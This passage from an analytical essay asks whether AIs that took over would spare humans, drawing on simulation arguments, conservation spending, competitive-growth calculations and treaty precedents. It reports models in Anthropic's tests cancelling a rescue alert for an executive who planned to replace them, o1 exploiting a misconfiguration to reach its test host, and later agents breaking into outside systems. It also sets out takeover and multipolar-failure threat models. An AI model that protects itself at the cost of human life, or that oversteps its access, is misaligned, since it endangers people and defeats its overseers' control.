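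Matolcsi lists other ways the plan could fail. The AI might not take the idea of simulations seriously, or it might think of so many possible simulators, with different wishes, that it ignored them all. Its goals might be so terrible that rewarding it would be wrong. It might also kill many people while taking over, when speed mattered more to it than ten planets. He still thinks the argument is strong enough to put the chance that an AI would kill literally everyone at no more than 80%. That depends on the AI giving a fair probability to simulations run by people like him, and nobody can reliably estimate that probability.

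Aliens might also pay an AI to spare humans. Greenblatt points out that only a few of them would have to care about humans, if those few would spend a reasonable share of their wealth. The commenter under his notes objects that they would have to care in a very specific way, so that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for the loss of humanity. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states to sell to aliens, but that gives it little reason to leave anyone on Earth. If the brain states of everyone alive would fit in a memory weighing about 130 grams, an AI could keep them to sell and still use the planet.

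### What people spend on other species

Conservation shows how far people act on their concern for other species when they have other uses for their money and land. *Financing Nature* (Deutz et al., 2020) estimated that the world spent $124–143 billion on protecting biodiversity in 2019. That was about 0.15% of global output, more than a million times the billionth that an AI might have to give up to spare humans. Some of the money served human interests, such as clean water and tourism, but the spending still supports Christiano's claim that people readily spend more than a trillionth of their income on other creatures.

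The spending hasn't been enough. In the same year, IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated that around a million species were threatened with extinction. Deutz and colleagues put the cost of adequate protection at $722 billion to $967 billion a year, or about 1% of output. They found that governments spent $274 billion to $542 billion a year on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that harmed nature.

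People let species die out when saving them all would take about 1% of their income. This doesn't show that an AI that cared about humans to a similar degree would refuse to spend a billionth of its own. The precedent is more worrying if the AI's costs were higher, because it was impatient or had only the Earth to build on so far. Governments have also been more willing to protect remote mountainsides than land somebody wanted, and an AI might be equally selective.

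### How current models weigh human lives

Researchers can put such choices to existing AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and worked out which values best explained their answers. Larger models chose more consistently. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave human lives considerable weight, but its answers implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in others, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

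If such answers reflect real preferences, the models place some value on humans, though not quite as their makers intended. But a model gives up nothing by answering, and a forced choice can produce a ranking even when the model has no settled preference. Rewording the question can also change the answer.

Tests that let a model act are somewhat more informative. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models a fictional company to work for. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models tested were willing to cancel it. Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that believes the danger is real. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a model that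 expresses concern for human life will protect a person when doing so conflicts with its goal.

Neither experiment tested anything close to the choice that Soares and Christiano are arguing about. The models were far weaker than a superintelligence and hadn't had the chance to reconsider or rewrite their goals. In the server-room test, the model's continued operation was also at stake, which is much more to give up than a billionth of a vast fortune.

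### Whether an AI would stop at a little sunlight

An AI that needed only a few gigawatts might leave people alone without caring about them. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argues against expecting this, citing a test of o1, an OpenAI model that had learned to reason at length before answering. o1 had to break into a program and read hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network and found that a configuration error gave it access to the system running the test. It tried to repair the program, failed, then started a new copy with an instruction to print the text. Reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and outside evaluators in 2026 describe much more capable agents exceeding the scope of their tasks, in some cases by breaking into other organizations' computers.

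Yudkowsky's explanation is that training rewards a model for solving hard problems, so it learns to try another route when the first one fails. o1's behavior is good evidence of persistence, but an AI can be persistent without wanting unlimited resources. o1, for example, had no further use for the network once it had the text.

He also argues that an AI might have a hundred different preferences, and if extra energy always helped a little with just one of them, it would have a reason to collect all the sunlight it could. Such an AI might still spare people. The AI with the satiable preference for human survival also wants everything for its main project, yet it spares people when w is greater than c. Wanting all the energy it can get doesn't make an AI indifferent to humans, though it does make an indifferent AI dangerous.

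Yudkowsky argues that people also could not rely on an AI that uses few resources. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another.

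## When competition makes a small cost large

An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to spare humans might still refuse to give up a third. If a takeover left several AIs in power, any one that delayed its growth to spare humans could lose a great deal to rivals that kept growing, even if the AIs as a group lost almost nothing.

### A month's delay between two rivals

Suppose two AIs have equal amounts of industry, and each doubles its industry every month. One stops expanding for a month to keep the Earth liveable. Its rival then has twice as much industry, so the share held by the AI that waited falls from a half to a third. If both then grow at the same rate and divide whatever they reach in proportion to their industry, the AI that waited ends up with a third less than it would have had. If both had waited, they would have lost only about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies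 within reach.

If the rival doubles n times during the delay, the AI that holds back is left with a share of

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

For a delay of one month, this gives:

| Doubling time | Share after waiting alone | Loss compared with not waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 27% | 46% |
| One month | 33% | 33% |
| Three months | 44% | 12% |
| One year | 48.6% | 3% |

When industry doubles only once a year, the rival grows by 6% during the month, and the AI that waits loses about 3%.

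The loss also depends on how close the rivals are in size. If every AI's industry doubles monthly, an AI that starts with 99% of the world's industry and waits a month loses about 1% of what it would have had. If ten AIs start out equal, one that waits a month loses nearly half.

Assuming a fixed delay of one month may make slow growth look safer than it is. An AI that kept its waste heat to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs could fall four to six doublings behind one that let the planet heat up. Its share would then drop from a half to between 6% and 1.5%, however long each doubling took. It could narrow the gap by starting to build in space early, but the worst case is still a loss of more than a third.

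Holding back alone might also achieve nothing, since waste heat warms the whole planet whichever AI releases it. Suppose people survive only if both AIs wait. With monthly doubling, the first AI faces these outcomes:

| | The rival waits | The rival expands |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI waits | Gets 1/2, people live | Gets 1/3, people die |
| The first AI expands | Gets 2/3, people die | Gets 1/2, people die |

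If the rival expands, the first AI saves nobody by waiting and loses a sixth of everything. If the rival waits, the first AI does better by waiting too only if it values human survival at more than a sixth of everything (2/3 − 1/2). An AI that valued human survival at a millionth of everything would therefore expand in either case. A rival with the same values would also expand, although both would prefer both waiting to both expanding, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

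An AI in this position could still keep some people alive in a shelter. Growing food under lamps for all eight billion people would take 80 terawatts, which is 7% of the power of an economy at the 1% heat limit. Growing it for a thousand people would take ten megawatts, which would make no difference to the competition. Competition therefore gives an AI that cares slightly about people a reason to save fewer of them, as well as a reason not to save the Earth.

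### Whether there would be rivals

Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that AIs at war might have to grow fast, or seize resources from people, to win. Growing a few days faster doesn't increase the total resources that everyone can eventually reach, but it can give one side a much larger share. He makes a similar argument about weak AIs that are still taking over. These AIs might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats, because winning would matter far more to them than the lives they took.

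Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily, which would keep any conflict short. Another commenter thought it plausible that several groups would compete, but put the chance at no more than 80%.

In the comment thread *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant argues that if AI made progress a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be like having weapons fifty years ahead of everyone else's. Even a country as small as Israel might then outgrow the rest of the world. The other participant doubts that the leader could act alone. It would probably need companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing advanced chips, and they could demand a large share of the profits or deal with the runner-up instead. Governments could also tax the factories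 that the leader built abroad. To own more than half of the world's useful machinery before others caught up, the leader might need physical capital to double in less than three months.

When growth is faster, an AI loses more by waiting, but it is also less likely to have a close rival. A six-month head start gives an AI 1.4 times as much industry as its rival if industry doubles every year, and 64 times as much if it doubles every month. With a 64-fold lead, the AI can safely wait. Soares's view is therefore most plausible when growth is very fast, unless the rivals start within weeks of each other. That might happen if companies had deployed several equally capable AIs throughout the economy before any of them took over.

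In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists an industrial race among the reasons people might not survive even if AIs care about them slightly. He attaches two conditions, that the AIs cannot coordinate and that sparing humans takes a substantial fraction of the resources of any one AI that tries it. The calculation for two rivals shows that the second condition could easily hold even when the total loss is tiny. Whether the AIs could coordinate is harder to judge, because it depends on what they can promise one another.

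### Firms and countries that can't slow down

Competition could also use up what people need without any AI deciding to take over. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, describes such a scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that manages staff and makes business decisions, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

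At first the web produces plenty of cheap goods for people, which makes it hard to argue in court that it harms consumers. By the time people agree that it threatens them, they depend on it for basic needs and its facilities are well defended. The firms gradually deplete or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, all of which machines can do without, and people die out. In one version, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose importance as production grows elsewhere.

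Critch tells the story several ways, with managers automating first in one version and engineers in another, because he thinks competitive pressure could produce the same ending in each. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't prevent that ending, since a competitor would take over the work. He suggests reducing the pressure and building AIs that strongly prefer to keep people alive. He also acknowledges research on industries where competition has raised safety standards.

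Critch's story is fiction, and its outcome depends on more than competition. It also depends on the firms' true objectives, which are a by-product of training that nobody fully understands. A firm that really served its owners could automate just as fully and compete just as hard without destroying their food supply. But loyal firms could still ruin shared resources. A firm's owners receive all of its profit and suffer only a small part of the damage it does to the air, so each firm could serve its owners faithfully while the firms together left all the owners worse off.

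*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that hand decisions to AI, and states that rely on people for defence or planning fall behind states that don't. As AI does more of the work, people earn and spend a smaller share of the economy's income, so businesses have less reason to make what people want.

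People might still grow richer for a while. Kulveit and colleagues expect that, in the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making even necessities unaffordable in an economy that looks wealthy. This is the same problem as rising rents, except that a government that protected its citizens from it would weaken itself against governments that didn't. Producers might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need.

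*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while human influence declines. But if AI undermined the economies and governments that supply its chips and electricity, a collapse could stop the race before it used up the land, though many people might die in the collapse.

Countries would face the same pressure as firms. Binder extends his argument about bans in single American states to countries. If the United States gave up automated industry and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI, and countries would be tempted to break the ban for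 as long as it lasted.

Spending on people can put a country behind its rivals. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of Binder's series on growth, compares two countries that start out equal and could each double production in about ten months by reinvesting everything. One does so, and the other reinvests half and lets its people consume the rest. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. The first country's government might decide that it couldn't safely be as generous as its neighbour, even if it wanted to be. But a country that already had far more weapons than its rivals, or trusted them to stick to a treaty, could safely let its people consume more.

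### The race for reserved land

On the American frontier, too, the country had less to lose from restraint than the people competing within it. The 25 million acres of the Great Sioux Reservation were little more than 1% of the land in what are now the 48 contiguous states, so the United States would have lost very little by leaving them alone. But a prospector who obeyed the treaty would probably see someone else stake the claim. A railway that waited could lose the route to a competitor, and territorial politicians wanted settlers and taxpayers who might otherwise go elsewhere.

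During the 1880s, settlers known as Boomers kept moving onto land in what is now Oklahoma that the Creek and Seminole had ceded so that the government could settle other tribes there, and the army kept removing them. At noon on 22 April 1889, the government opened nearly two million acres of this land to homesteaders, and about 50,000 people raced for plots of 160 acres. Some had slipped in early and hidden, and they claimed many of the best plots before people who had obeyed the rules could reach them. Because the first to arrive got the land, settlers also had reason to claim plots before they were worth farming.

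In 1901 the government used a lottery instead of a race to distribute Kiowa, Comanche and Apache land in Oklahoma. Settlers no longer gained by arriving first, but the tribes still lost the land because the government had already decided to open it to settlement. Rivalry can explain why settlers hurried and why those with scruples lost out to those without, but not why a government that could control the race chose to give settlers the land.

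That government is also the main difference between the frontier and a race among AIs. The United States had an army and courts with power over the competing settlers. The army held the Boomers back for years, and could have continued if Congress had wanted it to. After an AI takeover, no one would have such power over the AIs unless they created an authority themselves. They would also have more to lose by waiting, since a settler who missed one plot could look for another, but an AI that fell behind might never catch up. However, a handful of AIs might be able to negotiate a pact among themselves, which tens of thousands of settlers could hardly have done.

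### An agreement to leave the Earth alone

An agreement between competing AIs could make the loss from sparing humans small again. Suppose one of two equal and patient AIs values human survival at a millionth of its resources, and the other is indifferent. If both wait a month, each loses one part in 60 billion of its resources. The first could compensate the second in full and still give up only one part in 30 billion, about 30,000 times less than human survival is worth to it. Even if both had to wait six years, it would give up less than 1% of that value.

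At least one powerful AI would have to want people to live, though. If the AIs were all indifferent to people, they could end their rivalry and still use the Earth. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that they might divide the universe among themselves and forget to include humanity. Another compares them to colonial powers, which conquered other peoples despite constantly fighting each other. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without inviting any African state. In AI 2027, the two AIs merge, which also ends their rivalry without protecting people.

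Commenters on Soares's essay also disagree about whether AIs could reach such a deal. One says AIs could trade unless their goals were directly opposed. Another replies that game theory explains why coordination is hard, and that it isn't clear why AIs would find it easier than people do. An AI might be able to let a rival inspect its code, or the two might be able to build a system they both trust to enforce the deal. But each would have to rule out deception by a rival as capable as itself, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

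The agreement would also have to cover every AI able to build industry quickly. As Greenblatt points out, fast expansion would happen even if only some of the AIs wanted it, unless the others coordinated with them or fought them. An AI too weak to matter when the deal was made could become a serious rival within a few doublings.

The parties would then have to detect cheating quickly compared with the doubling time. An AI that secretly kept building for one week while the others waited would gain 17% if industry doubled every month, but just over 1% if it doubled every year. The others could respond by expanding as well, which would restore the balance but might ruin the Earth they had agreed to protect.

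An agreement on how to divide distant resources might work better than one on speed alone. An AI that was certain of receiving half the galaxies would gain little by having two-thirds of the industry when the probes left. But it would have to trust its rival to honour the division even if the rival became much stronger in the meantime. The United States broke similar promises to the tribes once it no longer needed to keep them.

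The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a modest precedent among human rivals. Twelve countries signed it, including the United States and the Soviet Union. While it is in force, nothing a country does in Antarctica can strengthen a claim to territory there, which removes much of the reason to move first. The treaty also lets members inspect each other's stations at any time, and in 1991 they agreed to ban mining. The agreement has lasted through decades of hostility between its members, but none of them has yet had much to gain by breaking it, because mining under kilometres of ice would be extremely expensive.
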